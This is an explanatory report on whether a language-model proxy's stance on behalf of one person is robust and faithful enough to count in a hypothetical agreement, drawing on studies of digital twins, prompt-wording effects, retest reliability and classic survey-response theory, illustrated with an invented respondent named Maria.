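# Whether a language model's version of one person's position is stable enough to enter an agreement

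## How a language model is made to speak for one person

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that computes how probable each possible continuation of a given text is. Given a profile of a real person, or the transcript of an interview with her, the model can answer a question that nobody has asked her. A model set up to answer as one particular person would is a proxy, and that person is the represented person. Market researchers usually call a proxy a "digital twin", and some researchers on collective decisions call it a "digital representative".

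Companies use proxies to test products, and social scientists use them to pilot surveys. A smaller group of researchers wants proxies to take part in decisions, where individual errors matter much more. A firm that polls two thousand proxies can tolerate many wrong answers as long as the errors cancel out. But someone whose proxy has accepted a rule on her behalf has cause to complain if a slightly different phrasing would have reversed that answer.

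Some of these decisions are agreements that nobody has made. A hypothetical agreement is one that people would reach under stated conditions, such as being well informed and free from threats. Contractualist theories of morality and politics use such agreements to justify principles. If everyone subject to a rule would accept it, that counts in its favour even if no vote took place. Finding out what they would accept is difficult. Rules for AI assistants affect a huge number of people, most of whom will never attend a meeting about them. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, give three reasons for letting software agents stand in for people. Agents could let people contribute to far more discussions than they have time for, to technical topics that would otherwise require training, and to choices that depend on information companies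 and governments cannot readily share. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, similarly describe representation as making an absent individual's preferences present in a decision through a proxy.

In a hypothetical agreement, a proxy's "yes" is evidence about what the person it represents would accept. It is poor evidence if it depends on the wording of the question.

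Maria is an invented example, and her interview and all figures about her are made up throughout this report. She has given a long interview and filled in a questionnaire, and someone has used both to build a proxy. The proxy receives two proposed rules for AI assistants. Rule A requires an assistant to say it is an AI when asked. Rule B allows an assistant to keep bad medical news from a user who asked not to be told. A rendering is a single answer given under one exact prompt, context and random draw, and its stance is the position it takes (accept or reject). When the prompt is fixed and nobody else is in the conversation, Maria's proxy accepts Rule A in 95% of renderings and Rule B in 60%.

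The agreement requires Maria's standpoint, meaning the positions and reasons she would use to accept or reject proposals. The proxy works in several steps from some text about her to a stance on Rule B.

### From the person to the answer

The first ingredient is material about the person, which may be as little as a demographic profile. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (Helm and Priebe, 2026) gives a typical profile of a single 59-year-old woman who is a professor with a high income. She is a generic simulated shopper, not a real person. Such a profile gives very little information about anyone's views. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni, 2026) tested whether profiles built from several attributes helped models match real Americans' answers in the World Values Survey, using more than 70,000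 respondent-question pairs. The profiles did not clearly improve the match overall, and in many cases they made it worse. On most questions, the answers barely changed.

Earlier survey answers give the model more information about a person. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes the common procedure, in which a respondent completes a long survey, researchers give the transcript to a language model, and the model predicts the respondent's answers to questions the researchers held back. The paper uses the Twin-2K-500 dataset, which covers over two thousand people and has 500 questions to build from and 88 to predict. The third kind of material is an interview. For *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed more than a thousand Americans for about two hours each.

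However long the material about a person is, it leaves things out. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes every digital twin as a lossy representation by design. Maria's interview might say a lot about her mother's illness and her opinion of doctors but nothing about AI assistants. To infer her views on AI assistants from that interview, the model has to rely on patterns it learned from other people's writing. Where the material contains little relevant information, the model can give the model default, which is the answer it tends to give when it has no information about the person.

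The model is then given an instruction. The prompt printed in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tells it to answer "as if you are the person described in the 'Persona Profile'", to stay consistent with that person's earlier answers, and to allow for human cognitive limits, uncertainty and biases. The prompt in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) begins "You are the Digital Twin of a specific human" and tells the model to treat the material as evidence of how the person behaves, not as a script to copy. These instructions are sensible for predicting how someone will fill in a form, but they may suit an agreement less well. If the agreement is supposed to rest on what Maria would accept when well informed, the model shouldn't be asked to simulate her lapses of attention. An instruction to simulate uncertainty could also itself produce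 some of the wavering that a later test detects.

The question comes next. It can be asked alone, as when Helm and Priebe ask for a bare yes or no, but it is often asked along with others. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) gives the model the persona material followed by all the held-back questions, and the model answers them in a single call. Since a language model produces its output piece by piece, each piece conditional on all the text so far, its answers to the early questions become part of the context for the later ones.

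What the model computes at this point is a probability distribution. If the reply is a single word, the model assigns some probability to "accept" and some to "reject", and the software draws one of them. A setting named temperature controls the draw. With p the probability of "accept" at temperature 1, and "reject" as the only alternative, the probability at temperature T is

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1−p)^(1/T))

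For Maria's proxy and Rule B, p is 0.6. At temperature 0.5 this becomes 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%. As T approaches 0 it rises to 100%, because the software then always picks the most likely word. Rule A goes from 95% to 99.7% and then also to 100%. So at temperature 0 the two rules look equally secure, although the model assigned them very different probabilities. This affects how to read published studies, because they use different temperatures. The twins in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research* ran at temperature 0, and Helm and Priebe ran theirs at 1.

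The formula only covers one-word replies. When a model writes out reasoning before its verdict, it samples every word of that reasoning too, and the probability of "accept" is a sum over all the lines of reasoning that could lead to it. Nobody can read that probability directly from the model. Helm and Priebe treat any response as one sample from a distribution that the user of a commercial model cannot see, so the only way to estimate the distribution is to ask the model repeatedly and count its answers.

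No step in this process uses Maria's own stance on Rule B. The material was about other things, the model's parameters come from training on other people's text, and the draw is random. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) state in *HABERMOLT*, a report on a public platform where proxies deliberate for absent users, that such agents hold no perspectives of their own. Maria's position can enter an agreement only through a rendering, so whatever alters the rendering can alter what she appears to have agreed to.

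### Four things that can change the answer

The random draw is the simplest source of variation. At any temperature above zero, Maria's proxy may accept Rule B on one run and reject it on the next, even when the prompt is identical. If the chance of acceptance is 60%, two runs disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). For Rule A, they disagree 9.5% of the time.

The second is wording, both of the question and of everything around it, including formatting that would not change a real person's mind about a moral question. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) uses three versions of one demographic prompt, each with the same information. One opens with "You are participating" and lists the demographics as bullet points, another opens with "Imagine you are a person" and puts them in a sentence, and the third opens with "You have been recruited"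 and sets them in an indented block.

Helm and Priebe have a small statistical model that separates these effects. Write logit(p) for ln(p/(1−p)), a scale on which probabilities can shift up and down without running past 0 or 1. Then the probability that proxy i says yes under wording j is given by

logit(p_ij) = logit(p_i) + u_j + e_ij

where p_i is the proxy's baseline, u_j is a push that wording j gives to every proxy alike, and e_ij is a push peculiar to that proxy and that wording. The random draw comes on top. Suppose some phrasing pushes Maria's proxy down by 0.5 in total. Rule B falls from 60% to about 48%, so the majority of renderings now reject it. Rule A only falls from 95% to 92%. The same disturbance reverses one stance and hardly touches the other, which is why a proxy can be dependable on some rules and useless on others. The shared term u_j has a further consequence for agreements.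 If it is large, a dozen proxies that all read the same phrasing will lean the same way together, and part of their unanimity will come from the phrasing.

The third influence is order, both of the options within a question and of the questions that come before it. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) lists answer order, along with role format, phrasing and formatting, among the influences that earlier studies have documented. When a model answers sixty questions in one go, order can affect many of the answers.

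The fourth is other speakers. The proxy may be talking to a person who disagrees with it, or to other proxies in a group. A change of stance can be proper here. If another participant points out that a patient kept in the dark might miss the chance to choose a treatment, Maria might drop her support for Rule B, and a good proxy should then drop it too. If the participant only repeats "are you sure?", she has no new reason to change her position. The order in which the proxies speak also gives her no reason to accept a different rule, but when Anthis and colleagues randomised that order, the agents that spoke later had more influence on the final policy.

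The changes that cause concern are irrelevant variations, which give the represented person no reason to answer differently. Deciding what counts as one takes judgment. Swapping "accept" and "reject" in the list of options is surely irrelevant. Replacing "keep bad news from a user" with "hide bad news from a user" is less clear, since "hide" suggests deceit and Maria may care about deceit. A preceding question about her mother's death might remind her of something relevant to Rule B. Helm and Priebe leave the surveyor to decide what makes two phrasings equivalent. Somebody designing an agreement among proxies would have to decide this as well, and the choice would matter more.

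Survey researchers have known for decades that people's answers also shift with the wording and order of questions, so it would be unfair to expect a proxy's answers never to shift. It is more useful to compare how much the proxy's answers shift with how much Maria's own would.

### Robustness and fidelity

A stance is robust if it stays the same when irrelevant details change. Fidelity is how closely the proxy's answers match those of the person it represents. Both come in degrees, and either can be present without the other. The cases in the table differ in what Maria, an invented person, would say if someone asked her directly.

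| | Matches Maria (high fidelity) | Does not match Maria (low fidelity) |
|---|---|---|
| **Robust** | The proxy accepts Rule A in 95% of renderings, and still does when reworded or reordered. Maria would accept it too. | The proxy accepts Rule A just as steadily, because the model accepts it for nearly everyone. Maria would reject it. |
| **Not robust** | The proxy accepts Rule B in 60% of renderings. Maria is torn, and would accept it on about six occasions in ten. | The proxy accepts Rule B in 60% of renderings. Maria would reject it every time. |

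The top right cell is the misleading one, and something close to it occurs in practice. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models given a person's own writing produce personality questionnaire answers that reflect that individual. In many configurations, the predictions stayed near the population average or the model's own prior, and low average error was not evidence of individual behaviour. GPT-4 was the best exception, but a limited one. For example, if seven people in ten would accept some rule, a model that answers "accept" for everybody is right 70% of the time and perfectly consistent, but its answers contain no information about Maria in particular.

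A proxy that gives different answers on different runs, as in the bottom left cell, is a fair likeness of someone undecided. To make this precise, Jarrett and colleagues first consider requiring a representative to reproduce the person's exact probability of every utterance in every situation. They find this too strong, since much of what a person says is style that doesn't affect the result, but also too weak as a test, since small discrepancies can compound over several rounds of interaction. Their own criterion substitutes the proxy for the person in the decision procedure and compares the expected value of the outcomes. The representative is as good as the worst such comparison across the procedures and valuations under consideration. In a procedure where Maria's vote can tip the result, a proxy that gives one answer on 60% of runs represents her well if she would waver in the same proportion,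 and badly if her mind is made up.

If Maria has a settled view on Rule B, her proxy's instability limits its fidelity. At most 60% of its renderings can be right if she would always accept the rule, and at most 40% if she would always reject it. Greater robustness raises the first limit but does not show which answer she would give. Testing robustness requires only the proxy and some computing time, but finding out her answer requires asking her. In a hypothetical agreement, the organisers have not asked her, and perhaps cannot, because the agreement concerns what she would say under conditions that do not exist. They can measure robustness on the rule itself, but they have to estimate fidelity from how well the proxy matched her on other questions.

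## Asking the same question again

The simplest test of robustness is to send the proxy the same prompt several times and compare the answers. Nothing Maria might care about changes between runs. If the proxy's stance still changes, it will probably also change when someone rewords the question.

### What temperature zero hides

At temperature 0, Maria's proxy accepts Rule B every time, so it gets a perfect score on a repeat test whether the language model gives "accept" a probability of 51% or 99%. On the logit scale of Helm and Priebe's model, 51% is only 0.04 above the tipping point, while 99% is 4.6 above it. A change of wording that lowered the logit by 0.05 would make the proxy at 51% reject every time, while the one at 99% would still accept. Temperature 0 therefore removes variation from the output without making the stance any firmer. For somebody checking the proxy, this is arguably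 worse than visible variation, which at least gives a warning.

There are two ways to get the lost information back. One is to keep the temperature at 0 and record the probability behind each answer, an option listed in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to using models to rate words. The other is to leave the temperature above 0, ask many times and count. Counting is slow in close cases. With n independent runs the standard error of the estimated probability is

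√(p(1−p)/n)

which for Rule B (p = 0.6) is 0.11 after 20 runs. That is too coarse to tell 60% from an even split. After 100 runs it is 0.05, which is just about enough.

Commercial services don't always allow either method. GPT-5-mini runs at a fixed temperature of 1, and *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports using an interface that didn't provide answer probabilities. Temperature 0 also doesn't guarantee identical output on these services. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), a study of models that mark physics work, gives two reasons. Providers process requests in batches, and some models route text through different internal sub-networks. Both can introduce small differences between runs, which could change the answer when two options are nearly tied.

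Temperature matters less when the profile already contains the attitude in question. *Calibrating the Instrument* (2026) wrote attitudes towards an institution into the profiles of 120 invented people and questioned them at temperatures of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. At every temperature, the answers about trust in the institution and its credibility correlated above 0.80 with the attitudes in the profiles. Maria's interview doesn't mention AI assistants, so her proxy has no stated attitude towards them to draw on.

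### How often a proxy repeats itself

Suchecki and Florès (2026) report the most detailed retest so far in *Answering the persona, not the person*. They built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from one real participant in the European Social Survey, with 500 from each of 28 countries. Each profile listed 31 attributes: country, nine facts such as age, health and household income, and 21 answers about personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions that the real person had also answered.

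Suchecki and Florès retested only GPT-5-mini. It answered all 15 questions three times for each of 1,000 profiles, in separate calls with no memory of earlier ones. They left Gemini out because they ran it at temperature 0 and expected near-identical answers. That expectation was probably fair, but the study therefore has no measure of how close Gemini's choices were.

GPT-5-mini gave exactly the same answer in 70.5% of pairs of runs, and all three answers matched in 57.9% of cases. Exact agreement treats a slip from 7 to 8 on an eleven-point scale as a full failure, so the study also reports the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between proxies and not from differences between runs of the same proxy:

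ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

The proxies were fairly steady by this measure, averaging 0.825 over the 15 questions, but steadiness varied by subject. They scored 0.947 on personal responsibility for climate change and 0.737 on willingness to let in immigrants of a different ethnic group.

A question can score high on one measure and low on the other. On interest in politics, GPT-5-mini had the highest exact agreement of any question (92.1%) and the lowest ICC (0.645). In the main study it answered "Quite interested" for 88.6% of the profiles, although only 33.2% of the real people had said so. Repeated answers therefore nearly always matched, and more than a third of the little variation that remained was chance. The proxies were least able to tell people apart on this question, even though exact agreement alone would make it look like the safest of the fifteen. The 95% acceptance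 of Rule A by Maria's proxy needs checking for the same reason.

Averaging can hide how much individual answers vary. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave personality questionnaires to fifty models without asking them to imitate anyone. Three items occurred twice with identical prompts, and the two answers matched in 70.5% of cases (by coincidence the same figure as above), with a correlation of 0.55. But the models' scores averaged over 35 other repeated items correlated at 0.915 from one presentation to the next. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), a test of how well models simulate users, found something similar when it ran two GPT-6 models three times each. Overall pass rates had a standard deviation of at most 2 points, yet the paper warns against treating the result on any single task as fixed. Averaging helps a firm that polls two thousand proxies, but an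 agreement about Rule B depends on one answer from each proxy, so each person's answer isn't averaged unless the organisers ask repeatedly.

A repeat test also gives the baseline for every other test of robustness. If 29.5% of answers differ between two identical calls and 30% differ after a rewording, the rewording had almost no measurable effect. Suchecki and Florès used their figure as the baseline when they deleted attributes from the profiles and counted how many answers changed.

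### How often a person repeats herself

The usual benchmark for a proxy's steadiness is how consistently people answer the same question twice. But comparing human and model retests is not straightforward. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* points out that some people change their minds between the two rounds, so human agreement understates how reliably people report their opinions. Memory can have the opposite effect, because a person may recall her first answer and repeat it to be consistent, which a fresh call to a model can't do.

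The best-known use of this benchmark is the interview study by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), whose current version is titled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. The 1,052 participants each spent two hours with an AI voice interviewer, then completed the General Social Survey (a long-running questionnaire on American attitudes), a personality test and some economic games. Two weeks later they repeated the survey, test and games. A language model given each participant's interview transcript predicted that person's answers.

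In the first version of the study, the proxies matched people's survey answers 68.85% of the time, and people matched their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time. Park and colleagues divided one by the other:

0.6885 / 0.8125 ≈ 0.85

This is the source of the often-repeated claim that interview proxies are 85% accurate, but the figure means that they predicted people 85% as well as people predicted themselves. An April 2026 revision, whose abstract appears in *generative agent simulations of 1 000 people*, gave separate figures for different kinds of material. The current version replaces those too, using a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and a human retest figure of 79.5%. It reports raw accuracy, so the last column below divides that by the retest figure.

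| Material given to the model | April 2026 version, relative to people's own consistency | Current version, raw accuracy | Current version, divided by 79.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 83% | 69.4% | 87% |
| Survey answers | 82% | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview and survey | 86% | 72.8% | 92% |
| Demographics only | 74% | 60.4% | 76% |

A figure of 92% sounds close to done, but there are two problems with reading it that way.

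First, the scale effectively starts at about 75%, the score for a model that knows nothing about Maria in particular. According to Park and colleagues, a model that always chose the most common answer in the sample would be right 59.3% of the time, and dividing that by 79.5% gives 75%. A fairer measure is how much of the distance from 59.3% to 79.5% each method covers. Demographics cover 5%, interviews 50%, and interviews with survey answers 67%.

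The second problem is that a proxy can match a person's answers more often than the person's own answers match each other. Suppose Maria would accept Rule B on nine occasions out of ten. Two of her answers would then agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A proxy that always accepted would match any one of her answers 90% of the time, a ratio of 1.10, because only her answer would vary. A proxy with a ratio of 1 could therefore still improve, and the 92% overstates how close the proxies are to the best possible prediction.

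The benchmark is still useful because it can show where people are consistent but their proxies fail to predict them. In the economic games that Park and colleagues ran with real money, people's choices two weeks apart correlated at 0.90. Proxies given interviews, survey answers or both reached correlations between 0.45 and 0.50, slightly lower than proxies given only demographics. None of them had a lower average error than a guess of the sample mean. The participants evidently had stable dispositions in these games that two-hour interviews about their lives did not convey to the model.

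### Repeating an answer that isn't the person's

Suchecki and Florès's proxies gave consistent answers when asked the same questions again, with an ICC of 0.825 for GPT-5-mini, the model they retested. But the proxies' answers correlated with those of the real people behind the profiles at only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. If the random variation in answers is independent from run to run, removing it would barely raise the correlation for GPT-5-mini. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the reliability, which gives roughly 0.259 / √0.825, or 0.285.

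The profiles contained more information about people's answers than the models used. Suchecki and Florès fitted an ordinary regression to the human answers, using the same 31 attributes, and its predictions for people left out of the fitting correlated with their answers at 0.44. The regression did have an advantage over the models, because it learned from other people's answers to the same questions.

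The study also offers an account of what the models did instead. For each question it takes the share of the variation in answers that the profile can predict, and expresses it in units of the total variation among real people:

explained variance = R² × Var(proxy answers) / Var(human answers)

For the real people this averaged 0.192, so someone's country, circumstances and values account for about a fifth of the differences in what people say. For the proxies it was 0.617 with Gemini and 0.468 with GPT-5-mini. People with similar profiles disagree with each other a good deal, while their proxies largely give the answer that seems to go with the profile. For example, on whether children should learn obedience, a single attribute (how much the person values following rules) accounted for 67% of what the profile could predict in GPT-5-mini's answers. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination.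 A proxy of Maria made this way would mostly represent people with her profile.

Noise in human answers could make people look less predictable than they are, but the study found that noise would have to account for more than three-quarters of the variation in human answers to a typical question to close the gap with GPT-5-mini. Even allowing for the different surveys, that seems very hard to believe, because people give the same answer two weeks later about 80% of the time.

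Asking the model again doesn't recover the individual's position either. The human variation that the profile leaves unexplained is 0.808, which includes everything from personal history to the mood of the day. Run-to-run variation in GPT-5-mini's answers was 0.098, or 12% of that. Even if the two amounts were equal, the model's variation would be the wrong kind, because it starts afresh with every call, while whatever distinguishes Maria from other people with her profile presumably persists from day to day.

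These proxies had short profiles and no interviews, and the prompt described each respondent as a "consumer", although the questions were social and political. Richer material made proxies more like the person and less like the model's default, at least on the questions Park and colleagues used. They compared their proxies with a generic simulation that was given no information about the person. Proxies with only demographics agreed with the generic simulation 75% of the time and with the person 61% of the time. Proxies with interview and survey answers agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time.

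The largest test on new questions gave less encouraging results. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects ranging from hiring algorithms to the sharing of misinformation. The average correlation between a person and a twin built from their Twin-2K-500 survey answers was 0.20, compared with 0.145 when the model had only demographics and 0.08 when it had no information about the person. The paper also reports an accuracy score, which is 1 minus the average error as a share of the answer scale. The full twins scored 0.748, the model with only demographics 0.746, the model with no information 0.734, and random answers 0.629. Most of the accuracy score therefore did not depend on information about the person.

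Peng and colleagues point to a difference in calculation to explain why 0.20 is so far below what Park's team found. The correlations that Park's team had published at that point ran across questions, for one person at a time, while those from Peng's team run across people, for one question at a time. Suppose nearly everyone agrees that an assistant shouldn't lie about being a machine, and nearly everyone rejects one that reports its user to the police for swearing. A proxy that reproduces these two majority views will track Maria's answers across the two questions, as it would almost anyone's. It may still fail to predict whether Maria is among the people who would accept Rule B. For an agreement about a single rule, the relevant correlation is the one across people.

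The calculation is probably only part of the explanation. In the current version of their study, Park and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.64 between proxies and participants on questions with ordered answers, rising to 0.74 after a correction for unreliability on both sides. Another likely factor is how much the source material covers the subjects of the questions. Park and colleagues estimate that their interviews contain explicit answers to about one in ten of the survey questions and give some basis for inferring another four in ten. Peng's team deliberately tested twins on subjects that the earlier questionnaires had not covered. A question about a proposed rule for AI assistants is likely to be more like those in Peng's study, unless the interviewer had such rules in mind.

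Zhang and Ma (2026) found a similar pattern in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, which tested several models on 17 tasks using the same pool of people as Peng's team. Average accuracy was between 67.8% and 72.0%, but most correlations on individual items were below 0.30, and in about half of the tasks they were no better than a random baseline could produce. Correlations across a whole set of answers from one person were much higher, as one would expect from the example of the two rules.

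A weaker form of repetition is to ask several questions on the same theme and check whether the answers are consistent. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models fill in a 68-item questionnaire about work, using the profiles of Lithuanian employees. The synthetic answers tended to be too coherent, with a standard deviation of 0.79 within one respondent's questionnaire, against 1.19 for real people. A statistical model trained on the synthetic answers predicted real people's responses worse than a constant guess (an R² of −0.14, compared with 0.28 after training on human data). If Maria's proxy gives ten compatible answers about honesty in AI assistants, that is weaker evidence of a settled view than ten compatible answers from Maria.

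### When the person is inconsistent

Suppose Maria herself accepts Rule B in one interview and rejects it two weeks later, having learned nothing new. Political scientists have argued for sixty years about what such a reversal means, and their answers differ on whether she had a position that her proxy could represent correctly.

Philip Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), studied a panel of Americans who answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many of them switched sides. Answers given four years apart matched about as well as answers given two years apart, whereas slowly changing opinions should have made them match less well. Converse suggested that some people held firm opinions, while many others had none and answered more or less at random to be polite to the interviewer. He later called these answers "non-attitudes". His two-group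 model fitted almost perfectly on one question, about the role of private business in housing and electric power, but less well on the others.

Christopher Achen analyzed the same panel in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He treated each answer as a true attitude plus measurement error. After he corrected for the error, the attitudes appeared very stable. He attributed the error mainly to vague questions, since people's education and interest in politics did little to explain how much error their answers contained.

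It is surprisingly hard to tell these accounts apart from the answers alone. Take a yes-or-no question that splits the public evenly, and suppose 30% of people give different answers in any two interviews. On Converse's account, 60% of people could have no opinion and toss a mental coin, and half of them would switch each time. On Achen's account, everyone could have an opinion that each interview gets wrong with probability e, where

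2e(1−e) = 0.30, so e ≈ 0.18

A third interview can't distinguish the two accounts. Any three yes-or-no answers either all match or contain exactly two mismatched pairs, so the share of people with three matching answers must be 1 − 1.5 × 0.30 = 55% on either account. The predictions differ slightly after a fourth interview, when 47.5% of people would have given four matching answers on Converse's account and 44.5% on Achen's.

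John Zaller and Stanley Feldman rejected the assumption, common to both, that a person with an opinion has a single stored answer. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), they proposed that people hold a mixture of considerations, many of them in conflict, and average over whichever ones come to mind when asked. When Zaller and Feldman asked respondents what they had been thinking about, many mentioned points on both sides, and those respondents' answers were less stable over time. The theory also explains why a question's wording and the questions before it matter, since both affect what comes to mind.

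Maria might have ten considerations about Rule B, six in favour (her mother did not want to know, people have a right to be left alone) and four against (a patient who isn't told can't choose a treatment). If we assume for simplicity that they all weigh the same and that each one comes to mind independently, her answer gets steadier the longer she thinks. She accepts 60% of the time if she answers from the first consideration that occurs to her, 65% if she goes with the majority of three, and 85% if she goes with the majority of 25.

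How a proxy should answer depends on which of these explanations is right. If Rule B is a non-attitude for Maria, she has no position for the proxy to represent. Even a proxy that matched her 60% exactly would only be reproducing her habit of replying to interviewers, and its "yes" would be no evidence that she accepts the rule. If Achen is right, Maria does have a position, and her answers waver because the questionnaire is faulty. The proxy should then be steadier than she is, and an organiser who can reach her should ask several clearer questions and average the results.

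On Zaller and Feldman's view, she had no ready-made answer, but she did have considerations from which to form one. A hypothetical agreement among people who have had time to reflect would then use the answer she would reach after going through those considerations. That answer may be firmer than any she has given. Of the three accounts, this is the most hopeful for anyone who wants to use proxies, but it sets a demanding standard. The proxy would need her considerations in roughly the same proportions, and a count of her yeses and noes doesn't provide them.

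The model also samples, but a proxy's run-to-run variation resembles this process only mathematically. Suchecki and Florès note that researchers often assume synthetic respondents vary in the same way. Their own results count against this, because the variation was too small and the profile controlled too much of the answer. When Maria's proxy accepts Rule B in 60% of renderings, the software is drawing from a distribution over words, and a profile that barely bears on the question could produce the same 60%. The proxy has a practical advantage in that anyone can ask it a thousand times and learn its probability almost exactly, but they can't tell from that number whether Maria is torn, has a firm view that the interviews recorded badly, or has never thought about the question.

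## Changing the wording

Running one prompt a hundred times gives an estimate, to within about 5 points, of the chance that Maria's proxy accepts Rule B, but only under that prompt. Whoever organises the agreement must choose one of many equally good phrasings of the rule, and the proxy's answer may depend on that choice. Published studies often leave this untested. For example, Taday Morocho and colleagues collected one answer per question and note that they did not estimate how much paraphrases or repeat runs would have changed their results.

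An organiser can paraphrase the question, reformat the description of the person, or reframe the issue. Each change can be irrelevant, but it can also produce a different question without anybody noticing.

### When a rewording changes the question

A paraphrase changes a question's vocabulary or grammar but keeps its content. "An assistant may withhold bad medical news from a user who asked not to be told" permits the same conduct as "if a user has asked not to hear bad medical news, an assistant may withhold it", so Maria has no reason to accept one and reject the other.

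Paraphrasing a question can change its meaning, though. For *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) had GPT-4 paraphrase questions on political and moral topics, and two of the three researchers then read all the English paraphrases. Of 657 on controversial topics, they threw out three that subtly changed the meaning. In one pair, one question was whether the government should provide a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants, and the other was whether it is the government's responsibility to offer one. Someone could easily think the government should do this without thinking it has a duty to.

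Helm and Priebe used 50 ways for a customer to say that he wants sneakers, and asked each simulated shopper whether it would be interested in the same product. A language model wrote and checked the list. Some entries don't seem equivalent, such as "I'm interested in buying a pair of running shoes" and "I'm looking to add sneakers to my collection". A real shopper might want sneakers but not running shoes, so part of the wording effect in their data is probably a reasonable response to a different product.

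Maria never sees the description of her that the model is given, so changing its layout could not give her a reason to answer differently. But a new format can change the information in it. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) sorts the formats in common use by how they assign the role ("You are a…", "Think of a…", or an interview transcript) and how they convey a demographic group. A prompt can call someone "a Hispanic woman", list her gender as a field, or call her "Ms. Garcia". If it gives only the name, the model has to infer her ethnicity from a surname she might have by marriage.

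A reframing describes the same conduct with a different emphasis. For example, Rule B could say that an assistant may "respect a user's wish" not to hear bad medical news, rather than "withhold" the news. This draws attention to the user's freedom to choose instead of what she is missing. People respond to such changes. In an experiment that Donald Rugg published in 1941, among people with an opinion, 54% of one group said the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy, while 75% of another group said it should not allow them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s and found a difference in the same direction.

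"Forbid" and "not allow" mean the same thing, so swapping one for the other is an irrelevant variation, even though it changes many people's answers. A variation is relevant if it gives Maria a reason to answer differently, whether or not she would. Adding a fact, for example that the user must choose a treatment this week, gives her a reason.

### A model of wording effects

Helm and Priebe's equation for the probability that proxy i says yes under wording j was

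logit(p_ij) = logit(p_i) + u_j + e_ij

with a baseline p_i for each proxy, a shared push u_j and a peculiar push e_ij. The baselines can cluster in the middle or pile up near a certain yes or a certain no. If "withhold" sounds sinister to the language model whoever it is imitating, that belongs in u_j. "Respect a user's wish" might have an unusually large e_ij for Maria's proxy because her interview describes how her mother refused to hear a prognosis.

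Both pushes average zero over all wordings. Their sizes depend on two parameters:

Var(u_j) = ρ/γ and Var(e_ij) = (1−ρ)/γ

The total variance of the pushes is therefore 1/γ, and ρ is the share of it that all proxies have in common. This share is also the correlation between the pushes that one wording gives to two different proxies. A wording pushes Maria's proxy and her neighbour's by the same amount when ρ is 1, but when ρ is 0, knowing that it pushed Maria's towards yes doesn't help us guess how it pushed her neighbour's.

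To estimate these quantities, Helm and Priebe had ten models from the Mistral 3 and Qwen 3 families answer the 50 sneaker phrasings as 100 invented shoppers, 20 times per phrasing for each shopper. One model always said yes. For the other nine, ρ was between 0.09 and 0.48 and the total variance was between about 0.75 and 6.25, so a typical push was 0.9 to 2.5 on the logit scale. The variance and push estimates are somewhat too high because 20 repeats leave noise in each estimated probability, which adds roughly 0.2 or more to the variance, and the procedure doesn't subtract it. The models also had to answer in one word, without reasoning first, from profiles of five demographic facts, so a proxy based on a two-hour interview might well be steadier.

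Even a shift at the low end of the range can reverse a close decision. Suppose some phrasing shifts Maria's proxy by −1 logit in total. The probability of accepting Rule B falls from 60% (logit 0.41) to about 36% (logit −0.59), and the probability of accepting Rule A falls from 95% (logit 2.94) to about 87.5% (logit 1.94). The proxy now rejects Rule B in most renderings but still accepts Rule A in a large majority of them.

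The model also gives the chance that a randomly chosen wording reverses the majority. This happens when the push is below −0.41 for Rule B, or below −2.94 for Rule A. If pushes have a standard deviation of 1, about 34% of wordings reverse the majority on Rule B and fewer than one in 500 do so on Rule A. With a standard deviation of 1.6, the estimate for the 14-billion-parameter Mistral model, these figures rise to 40% and 3%. So an organiser who uses only one wording of Rule B has roughly a one-in-three chance of recording a rejection from a proxy that leans towards acceptance, and at temperature 0 that rejection would look unanimous.

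### Finding a difference where there is none

The shared push also makes the usual statistical tests unreliable. Helm and Priebe split the sneaker phrasings into two halves and compared them as if they described two products. Since both halves describe the same product, a test at the 5% level should report a preference about one time in twenty. The sign test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test reported one far more often, with rates above 80% in the worst settings.

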